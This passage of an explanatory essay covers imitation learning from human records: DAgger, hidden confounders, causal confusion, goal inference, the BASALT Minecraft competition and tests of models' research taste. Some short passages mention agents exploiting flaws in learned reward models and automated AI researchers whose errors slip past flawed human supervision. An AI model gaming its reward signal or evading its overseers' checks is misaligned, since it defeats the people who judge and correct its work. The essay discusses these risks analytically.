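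The technology company T-Tech trained a model partly on the requests that its internal software sends to language models. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) found that a version trained without internal data did almost as well on public benchmarks. They also added the company's own comparisons of better and worse answers to the training data for the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. This lowered the final model's score on T-Tech's internal test from 70.7 to 68.6 and made its answers about a quarter longer, possibly because it had picked up superficial habits of style. But these records are mostly requests from software and contain little of how skilled staff work.

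Tests on public code histories are easier to interpret. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents summaries of a project's past pull requests. The average share of problems solved across six models rose from 69.2% to 72.9%. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) found that even unedited commit histories helped.

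In both cases, a problem counted as solved if the program passed its tests. *Learning to Commit* (2026) points out that such tests don't check whether new code fits the project's style and overall design or reuses existing code. Experienced programmers argue about these things in code reviews, so the benchmark misses much of the judgement that the records might contain.

Newer records may also contain less of people's own work. Kini and colleagues report that AI now writes or drafts more than 75% of the code at Google. In the customer-support study, the best workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The AI firm was still using top workers' chats to train the assistant, so the training data included some of the assistant's own advice.

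## Why can a system copy behaviour and still miss its aim?

A system can predict a person's recorded actions as well as the recording allows and still be bad at the person's job. Collecting more recordings can fix some failures of imitation, but more of the same kind won't help if the person acted on something the recordings leave out. The developer then has to record the missing information, or let the system ask about it or find it out.

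### Small mistakes add up

Behavioural cloning, as with the screen recordings, makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. If π(a | o) is the probability that the clone's policy (its rule for choosing actions) gives to action a after observation o, training maximises

sum over all recorded steps of log π(a | o)

This formula doesn't include what the person wanted. It also covers only the situations the person encountered. If a clone opens the wrong menu, it reaches a screen that a competent demonstrator never reached, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

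Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much a clone's errors can compound. If a clone errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The limit grows with the square of T because there are T chances to go wrong and one error can spoil all the steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes. If errors didn't spread, the average would be 0.1.

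Their remedy is a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first version on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The expected harm from the clone's mistakes then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches and u is the most harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can fix the mistake in a few steps, such as by closing a wrong menu, u is small. But if she can't, as when a magazine containing a libel is already in the shops, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

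Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* to train language models to fix real software problems. At each turn of an attempt, either a small "student" model or a stronger "teacher" model acted, chosen at random, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also supplied the action it would have taken at every turn. The larger of two students then solved 29.8% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method they tried. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a similar approach in which the student starts each attempt and the expert finishes it.

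The teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment was another AI model, which could answer at every turn of every attempt. Few human editors would agree to do that, so DAgger is much more practical for transferring skill from one model to another than from people to a model.

Compounding errors may also matter less for office work than the classic result suggests. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that for discrete choices, such as words or buttons, changing the training formula may be enough to keep performance from worsening as tasks get longer. For continuous movements, such as a robot's, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent this. Roboticists often have the robot commit to a short sequence of movements at once, as the gallbladder robot did. *Why Does Action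 Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of this method's benefit to predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states, which provably reduces the compounding.

Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that when a system copies an expert, its errors may compound mainly because it can't represent what the expert was doing, rather than because it has seen too few examples. A common reason is that the expert knew something the system doesn't.

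### The clerk who phones her suppliers

Suppose a clerk handles invoices from new suppliers, and half of the suppliers are fraudulent. She phones each one and can tell from the call whether it is honest. She pays the honest suppliers and holds the other invoices. The company's log contains every invoice and decision but not the calls, and the invoices all look alike.

A clone trained on this log finds that the clerk paid half of a large number of identical invoices. The policy that makes the log most probable is

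π(pay | invoice) = 1/2

so the clone pays at random. Out of 100 invoices, the clerk gets all 100 right. The clone gets about 50 right, pays about 25 fraudsters and leaves about 25 honest suppliers waiting for their money.

A log of a million invoices would only make the estimate of one half more precise, and a larger model would produce the same estimate. The usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because no system could predict the clerk's decisions any better from this log. If the developer compared the share of invoices paid, the clone's share would match the clerk's exactly.

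*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that fly over a highway and record the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights, which drivers use when deciding whether to slow down. In a simple mathematical version of this example, the human driver scores 1, and a system that matches the recorded behaviour perfectly scores 0.5.

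They also prove when imitation can succeed. Roughly, a clone can match the expert's results if, once everything in the recording is taken into account, nothing hidden affects both what the expert does and how well it turns out. A supplier's honesty affects both, so the clerk's clone fails. If she had tossed a coin to decide which of two company bank accounts to pay from, a clone that used each account half the time would do as well as she did. The editor's threatened lawsuit is like the supplier's honesty, since it influenced her decision and would have influenced what happened if she had published.

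This test considers only which things cause which. Even when it fails, the particular numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a method that uses the earlier part of each recording to separate out hidden influences. It needs no new contact with the expert, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold in all real applications. No such method can help with the clerk's log, because each supplier's history is blank.

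### Taking its own action as evidence

Now suppose suppliers come back with more invoices. A language model, or any other model that predicts the next item in a sequence, can use a supplier's whole history, which should help. But that history includes the model's own actions, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that those actions can badly mislead it.

Suppose now that the clerk phones about every invoice, bases her decision only on the call, and is right 95% of the time. She therefore pays 95% of honest invoices and 5% of fraudulent ones. After a payment, the delivery goes missing 10% of the time if the supplier is honest and 60% of the time if the supplier is a fraud. The log now includes payments and missing deliveries, but still no calls.

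In the log, a payment is good evidence of honesty. By Bayes' rule,

P(honest | clerk paid) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

When the model itself pays a new supplier, it has made no call. It was as likely to pay a fraud as an honest supplier, so its payment says nothing about which this one is:

P(honest | model paid) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues write the second probability as P(honest | do(pay)). The "do" marks an action that was chosen without the clerk's information. An ordinary sequence model has no such marker. A payment in its history looks the same whoever made it, so the model uses the first calculation when it needs the second. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Here is what it does to the estimated chance that a supplier is honest:

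| What has happened so far | Own payments counted as the clerk's | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 50% | 50% |
| Model pays | 95% | 50% |
| Delivery goes missing | 76% | 14% |
| Model pays again | 98% | 14% |
| Second delivery goes missing | 91% | 3% |

Each payment multiplies the model's estimated odds that the supplier is honest by 19, and each missing delivery divides them by only 6. The model therefore keeps paying a supplier that never delivers, and those odds tend to rise with every invoice.

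A less accurate clerk would have been a better teacher. If she were right only 80% of the time, each payment would multiply the odds by 4, and the missing deliveries would outweigh the payments. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports similarly sharp transitions in a simulated game with five options, one of them correct. A small change in the expert's error rate or in the noise in the feedback could turn a clone that matched the expert into one that repeated its first choice for 2,000 rounds. That first choice was right one time in five. Engineers had already seen self-driving cars repeat their last steering or braking action in this way.

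Interactive training corrects the delusion. If the clerk advises on suppliers that the model has already paid, she will tell it to hold about half of their next invoices, and it will learn that its own past payments don't indicate whether to pay the next one. The method resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it is needed for a different reason. DAgger adds little once a clone can predict the expert's actions exactly, whereas hidden context biases a model trained only on recordings, however powerful it is and however much data it has.

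But the clerk's advice doesn't reveal which new suppliers are honest, so the model still has to guess about the first invoice. It does better later only because missing deliveries reveal which suppliers are fraudulent. Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive methods can match the expert's average results in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes can be corrected. If deliveries went missing equally often from honest and fraudulent suppliers, practice wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

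Ortega and colleagues describe the problem as open when a system has only old recordings to learn from and no expert to ask. They stress that a shortage of data is not the cause. Even a log containing every possible sequence of events wouldn't show which hidden fact lay behind each one, so the developer would have to make assumptions about what is missing.

The simplest solution is to record the calls, so that the model's data includes what the clerk heard. Ordinary cloning then works. Any other evidence that reveals whether the supplier is honest would work nearly as well, and Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in the many domains where the observations are informative enough. The screen usually shows everything an agent needs to find a menu, but it usually doesn't show everything an agent needs to decide whether a magazine should run an article.

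They also warn about adding a model's output to its own training data, because training on that output reinforces the model's mistakes. The customer-support assistant faced this risk because it learned partly from chats that contained its own advice.

### When recording more makes things worse

A clone can also go wrong when it has too much information, so recording everything is not always better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the system never brakes. Without images of the dashboard, it would have had to learn when to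 brake from what was on the road, such as pedestrians.

In causal confusion, unlike in the clerk's case, the recording contains the true reason for an action, but also other things that go along with it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl.

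De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared two driving systems in a realistic video game. The systems were identical except that one was also given the car's recent path. That system was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings not used in its training, but when it drove, it went about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues got similar results in simple computer games when they added the player's previous action to the screen.

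Workplace recordings contain many cues like the brake light. If an editor usually opens a blank email before she clicks "Return to writer", a clone may learn to return drafts whenever a blank email is open. It would score very well on her past decisions without having learned anything about articles.

De Haan and colleagues address this by training a policy that can act on any of many guesses about which inputs matter, then testing to find the right guess. The system can ask the expert about the situations where the guesses disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Alternatively, it can try the guesses out and keep whichever scores highest, but this doesn't work for a fuzzy aim, which has no reliable score.

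Developers can also record what the person was looking at. During training, *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to reduce causal confusion. Eye-tracking like that in the Ego-Exo4D glasses could therefore be more useful than recording another screen, because it narrows down which of the many visible things the person used. It would show that the editor went back to the sixth paragraph, but not what she thought was wrong with it.

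### Inferring the goal

Perhaps the system should work out what the person wants and pursue that. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by looking for a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. If it worked, it would solve several problems with copying, because a goal still applies in situations the person never faced, and a system that had learned the goal could pursue it better than the person did.

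Researchers have to assume something about how people get from goals to actions. A common assumption is that people usually choose well but sometimes slip:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the result)

The person nearly always picks the best action when β is large and picks at random when β is zero. The computer searches for the values that make the recorded actions most probable.

Many goals fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling the value someone places on every outcome doesn't change which action is best for them. Some of it comes from watching people in too few situations. A clerk who pays every invoice on the day it arrives may want to help suppliers or to keep an empty inbox, and only an unusual invoice would show which. If people always chose the best action for their goals, observing them in enough different settings would resolve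 this second kind of ambiguity.

But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both parts. For any reward, some planner produces exactly the behaviour the observer saw.

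Take an editor who returns thin drafts and publishes good ones. Here are four explanations:

- She wants good articles and judges them well, apart from some biases.
- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and succeeds every time.
- She wants bad articles, and her judgement is so perverse that she keeps publishing good ones.

All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no amount of observation can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do in such cases, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that describes the editor's behaviour needs very little extra code to add "and she wants nothing" or "and that is exactly what she wants",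 so these two explanations are among the simplest available. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one because it only reverses the signs of the goal and the planner.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. They argue that a full account of human biases must contain a great deal of detail. The result about reversed goals is troubling even without this claim.

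Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering the easiest version of the problem he could. In his "easy goal inference problem", a computer with unlimited processing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this version unsolved. The usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and more accuracy can't provide that. Simple assumptions about mistakes work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city.

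When the subject is an AI, researchers can look inside it to try to separate its goals from the other causes of its behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They estimated the model's information about its position from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which squares it valued. The inferred values predicted 45% of its moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

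An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model lacked information about the wall or had the goal of hitting it. The researchers could rule out the first explanation in those cases, but they say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. An editor is much harder to study than a model in a grid, and nobody can read her internal activity as the researchers read the model's.

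### How people manage it anyway

People constantly infer each other's goals and usually reach the same conclusions. When an editor returns a draft, for example, none of her colleagues thinks she values returning drafts for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a system given a few of these assumptions can learn the rest from data.

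Language models may already have many of these assumptions. Novels, advice columns, court judgments and performance reviews are full of people explaining other people's behaviour, and a model that has learned to predict this text should give the perverse explanations very low probability. This is probably the best practical answer to the proof, which concerns a learner with no assumptions beyond simplicity. But text supplies the usual explanation, so it makes "the draft was thin" far more likely than "she wants bad articles" and does much less to separate "the draft was thin" from "the company threatened to sue". Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and between people, and that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, so a model that has learned from all this text still has to settle on someone's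 assumptions.

Watching a person in several contexts is more useful once those assumptions are in place. If the editor returns this writer's draft but publishes equally thin drafts by other people, thinness is a poor explanation, and a sensible observer will look for another. The observer may not find it, but will know that something is missing. In the clerk's case, if other clerks who handle identical invoices also pay exactly the honest half, they must all be getting information from outside the invoices.

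Asking the person is often the quickest way to find out. A system would learn about the clerk's phone calls by asking one question, and it could choose its questions as de Haan and colleagues do, by looking for cases where its possible explanations predict different actions. Questions about what the person knew and did work best, because people are much better at reporting this than at explaining what caused their choices.

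A system can still miss the aim when it learns from people's comparisons of results. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that inferred rewards in three robot tasks from people's choices between pairs of attempts. Causal confusion appeared even with large numbers of comparisons. Learning took fewer examples when people deliberately tried to teach, but no way of collecting the preferences prevented the confusion.

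### Does an imitator need to know the aim?

Much of this difficulty arises only if the system must do better than the person it learns from or handle something that person never faced. A developer who wants an AI to edit as well as a good editor could have it copy the editor's behaviour without working out what the editor wants.

A system can seldom copy behaviour exactly, and Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the result then depends on how it approximates what it can't reproduce. Suppose an editor often cuts a weak paragraph and writes a new one to bridge the gap. A system that is good at cutting but bad at bridging will match more of her actions if it makes the cut, even though this leaves the article worse. If the system were instead trying to improve the article, as she was, it would keep the paragraph.

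Christiano thought the sensible response was to fall back on having the system maximise either the goal it inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce what she would have done. But imitation was supposed to avoid maximising a score, so he also thought it worth trying to fix direct imitation.

The clerk's clone can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Every decision it makes is one she might have made, and it has no plan of its own. It is probably safe by the standard of Cohen and Hutter, who are concerned with human extinction, but it pays a quarter of all invoice money to criminals.

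One way to fix imitation is to have the system copy how people generalise as well as what they do. This is the idea behind a research proposal called imitative generalisation, which grew out of Christiano's work. Imagine photographs of dogs in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a white background means "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. A person who was told "huskies are dogs with white backgrounds" would find this absurd, even if she had never seen a husky. So the proposal is to search for a set of notes, z, that maximises

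log(how plausible people find z) + sum over examples of log(probability that people using z give to the right label)

People then use the best notes to label new photographs, and the system learns to imitate those labels. One note on the clerk's log might be that she checks suppliers in some way the log doesn't show. People would find this far more plausible than a preference for paying at random. The developer still couldn't tell from the notes which suppliers passed, but would know what to record.

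The notes are hard to produce because people have to be able to understand them. A complete guide to recognising dogs would be very long, and some of what people use to recognise them can't easily be put into words. The editor's unease at the sixth paragraph would be similarly hard to write down. Researchers have suggested that the notes could include a neural network with labelled parts, but somebody would then have to check that the labels were true. Nobody has turned the proposal into a complete working method.

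### How a copy can beat the original

It may seem that an imitator can never be better than the people it copies. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out a mathematical model in which it can, for five reasons:

- People make random errors, and many of these cancel out if the system gives their average answer.
- People mostly write about what they know. A system that predicts the usual answer will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects.
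- The system can combine things that different people know.
- It may start from different assumptions and so find patterns that people missed, such as a cycle in old astronomical records.
- It can learn people's tacit knowledge from their judgements, and then use it to make things that they would recognise as good but couldn't have made.

In Cunningham's model, the answer to a question is a sum of separate effects, so a system can combine what different people know about each one. Suppose two magazine editors both know that articles with interviews and photographs get 11,000 readers. The first has also tried leaving out the interviews, and got 5,000. The second has tried leaving out the photographs, and got 7,000. Neither editor knows enough to predict how many readers an article with no interviews or photographs would get. A system that learns from both editors' records can work out that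 interviews add 6,000 readers and photographs add 4,000, so that article should get 1,000.

The model is deliberately simple, and real editorial judgements can't just be added together. Averaging is also less useful when people disagree because their standards differ, not because they make errors, since the average of two good editors' styles may be one that neither would accept.

Unlike copying, producing work that scores highly on a model of people's judgement means searching for a maximum again. In Cunningham's example, a system learned from people's ratings of summaries, then wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. If the model of the editor's judgement has flaws, a system that searches hard for articles she would like will also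 find articles that score highly because of those flaws.

In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence that AI systems trained to imitate people outperform the best people. AI systems have since surpassed people at many more tasks, but developers also train them heavily with reinforcement learning, so their success is a poor test of his model.

The model also predicts when imitators will do worse than the people they copy. This happens, for example, when people write confidently about things they don't understand, so that the system averages experts with everybody else, or when people record only some of what they observed, as the clerk did.

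Even so, a system trained on the clerk's log could become better at the job than she is, if the invoices were not identical. To predict her decisions well, the system has to work out which suppliers are honest, and it has to do so without phoning them. Suppose fraudulent suppliers tend to have new bank accounts or reuse each other's addresses, and she has never noticed. Training would favour a system that used these signs, because they predict what she decides after the call. With enough invoices, the system might spot most frauds before she called.

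## Do demonstrations work for tasks that no score can judge?

The clerk's company will eventually find out how well her clone is doing, because a supplier either delivers or doesn't. A magazine has no such test of its editor's work, so researchers have to ask people what they think of the results to find out whether copying works for aims like the editor's.

In the few experiments of this kind, demonstrations helped but were not enough. In a Minecraft competition, agents that copied people did far worse than people, and the best ones relied heavily on hand-written rules. Other agents got close to human performance by training on people's judgements as well as their actions, but the tasks were easier to judge. In professional work, researchers have tested whether AI models share experts' judgement. These tests don't show whether recordings of experts would improve the models' judgement.

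### A house in the style of the village

In 2021 and 2022, researchers ran a competition called BASALT, short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks. It took place in Minecraft, the game that OpenAI used for *Video PreTraining*. Teams had to build agents for four tasks:

- Find a cave and stop inside it.
- Build a beautiful waterfall, then stop at a spot with a scenic view of it.
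- Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- Build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, then give a brief tour of it.

The organisers described these tasks in words and provided no score. They wrote that the house needn't copy another house exactly, and that slight deviations were more interesting as long as the style stayed the same. Judging those deviations is a small version of the baker's problem of judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal.

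The teams got recordings of people doing the tasks, including every key press and mouse movement, instead of a score. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) puts the 2022 collection at more than 600 hours. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which describes the data for other researchers to use, reports 361 hours in 13,928 videos. It classes 95% of the demonstrations as successes, but this means only that the player chose to end the attempt instead of dying or running out of time, not that the house suited the village.

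People judged the agents by watching videos of two of them attempting the same task and choosing the better one, or calling it a draw. In 2022, the judges were 65 online workers who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. They had to give written reasons, and the organisers threw out 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 comparisons.

A rating system called TrueSkill then estimated each agent's skill from its wins, losses and draws, much as chess ratings do. The organisers rescaled the ratings for each task:

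score = (agent's rating − average rating) / spread of the ratings

They set the spread to at least 1 so that tiny differences between similar agents wouldn't look large. A score of zero is about average for the group. The scores only show how agents compare with others in the same competition, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a house is twice as good as one that scored 1, and scores from 2021 can't be compared with those from 2022.

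These are some of the 2022 results:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' behavioural clone | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
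| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both people beat every agent on every task. The clone beat random actions, but it started from the *Video PreTraining* model, which had already learned to get around in Minecraft. The table has no entry for that model without the extra training, so it doesn't show how much the clone learned from the recordings of these four tasks.

### How much did the winners copy?

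The winning team, GoUp, noticed that all four tasks involved walking around, finding the right place and then doing a job there. Its agent learned to walk around by copying people. To find the right place, the team labelled thousands of images from the demonstrations and trained programs to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. For the jobs themselves, the team mostly wrote code by hand. To build a house, the agent ran fixed routines for the pillars, walls and doors, and used the screen image to work out which stage it had reached and to straighten its view.

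The agent that built the best houses followed rules that its programmers had worked out and written down, rather than learning to build by watching people. This fits the evidence from surgeons, who could describe much more of their skill once someone made an effort to elicit it.

GoUp's rules worked less well for the parts of a task that required taste. Its agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but Milani and colleagues found that it struggled on everything else the judges considered, including choosing a good location and taking a good picture. An automatic test for a waterfall would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses.

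UniTeam relied much more on copying. Its agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its own and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after about six seconds. It was the best agent at finding caves, the only task that didn't require building anything, but about average at the others.

Imitation did better in the 2021 competition. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team, KAIROS, combined movement learned by imitation with hand-written routines and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The runner-up, Obsidian, used only the demonstrations and scored almost as well, averaging 0.61 against 0.67. The organisers thought a second round of judging could easily have changed the order of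 the top three.

Obsidian used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers both a reward and a way of acting. Its agent had a memory of what it had recently seen and done, which helped it learn to stay near the waterfall after making it and then end the task. Agents without a memory tended to wander off. So demonstrations can teach the order of a task to an agent with a memory. In 2022, the third-place team got a similar result by writing a rule that pouring out the water meant it was time to climb down and take the picture. None of the 2021 teams made much progress on the house, though, and they all got similar scores for it.

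KAIROS also won a prize for the most human-like agent, which the judges chose by comparing videos in the same way. So an agent can look more human than its rivals even when much of its behaviour comes from hand-written rules.

### Learning from people's judgements

If copying isn't enough, a developer could collect people's opinions of an agent's attempts and train a reward model to predict them. The agent can then practise using the reward model's predictions as a score.

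A third team in the 2021 competition, NotYourRL, tried this but ran out of time to collect opinions, so it made them up using three rules. Clips of people always ranked above clips of the agent, clips of the agent always ranked above clips of random actions, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy on every task. But training against it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team entered a version trained only by imitation.

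Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For example, a model can recognise a clip of a person from how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about waterfalls. They expected real human opinions to work better.

Two teams tried to use such opinions in 2022, when the rules allowed up to 10 hours of human feedback for retraining. They scored −0.36 and −0.38 on average, slightly below the organisers' clone. Both teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, still won research prizes for their methods. The scores are weak evidence against the idea, because ten hours spread over four tasks is very little and KABasalt also had trouble getting reinforcement learning to work with a large model.

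DeepMind had more success in the Playhouse, a simulated house where two players control characters and talk to each other. *Video PreTraining* used people playing alone, but here one person made up requests to handle objects, answer questions, or both, and another carried them out. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) gives two reasons for starting with imitation. An agent that begins by acting at random would need an enormous number of interactions with people to learn anything, and people are more willing to keep playing with an agent that shows basic competence.

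*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the next stage. People played with the cloned agent, and raters watched videos of some of these sessions and marked how well it was doing. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' judgements, then used it to improve the agent through reinforcement learning. In the final test, people played with the agents and judged whether the agents had succeeded. The agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded more often than the one trained by imitation alone, and reached 92% of human performance.

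The 92% figure is relative to how often people succeeded in the same role, so if people had succeeded at 90% of requests, the agent would have succeeded at about 83%. Still, the final test used live partners instead of the reward model's predictions, so an agent that had only learned to exploit flaws in the reward model would probably have disappointed the people playing with it.

The contrast with NotYourRL suggests that demonstrations give an agent a good start and that real judgements can then take it further. But Playhouse requests were open-ended mainly in their wording. A person who asks for an object knows what she meant and can usually see whether the agent has brought it. Judging whether a house belongs in a village is harder, and judging whether an article is ready is harder still.

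DeepMind's more recent game-playing agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), follows written instructions in many virtual worlds. Programs check the results where they can, and people watch videos of the rest to decide whether the agent completed the task. That is a narrower question than the one the BASALT judges answered. DeepMind also greatly expanded its tests and revised the scoring programs to match what it meant by success. The first SIMA agent scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones, and at least some of that drop may be because the earlier programs counted some failures as successes.

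Today's agents can build small video games, so they would probably do much better at the BASALT tasks than the 2022 agents, which struggled to build an animal pen. The competition is still useful because it compared methods unusually directly on tasks that no score can judge. In both years, hand-written rules did at least as well as copying human demonstrations.

### Do models share experts' taste?

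Professional work is much more expensive to test than building a Minecraft house, because the judges must be able to do the job themselves, not just know a little about Minecraft. AI researchers have started by testing work from their own profession.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

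Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which the researchers felt strongly confident. Agreement was always measured against the other pair, who hadn't been part of the conversation, so the rise wasn't simply due to people persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

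Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, though they were among the best models at other work.

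Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right, compared with 46 for random guessing and about 71 for the researchers. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, and the best score among many models is likely to include some luck.

A low score could also mean that a model consistently prefers something the researchers don't, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this. When two proposals address the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

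The comparison with people isn't quite fair. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

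*TASTE* tests judgement and doesn't involve training on behavioural data, so the low scores are not evidence that recordings of researchers wouldn't help. The discussions would be interesting to train on because experts explain to each other why they disagree and sometimes change their minds. Baig and colleagues used the discussions to get better labels and to study why experts disagree.

Models look much better on a kind of research taste that can be scored. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the results. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computing counts as having twice the taste. By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before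 that.

Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the scoring may not explain the whole contrast, but the contrast is what Wei's rule about easily verified tasks would predict. It also matters how research taste is defined, because a company could truthfully report that its model's taste is improving rapidly when the model still can't judge which project is worth doing.

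### What does an expert's approval prove?

All of these tests of fuzzy aims depend on someone's approval, and people can approve of things that turn out badly. *rTaste* (2026) gives an example. In an earlier study, research ideas written by models were judged better than people's, but that advantage disappeared when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the ideas. Training a model to win the first comparison would have made its ideas more appealing without necessarily making them better.

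*rTaste* also cites evidence that AI models are strongly biased towards approving proposals, so replacing the human judges with models could make matters worse. People who know their judgement is unreliable can't always tell where it went wrong. Anthropic's alignment blog cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement can miss the researchers' errors.

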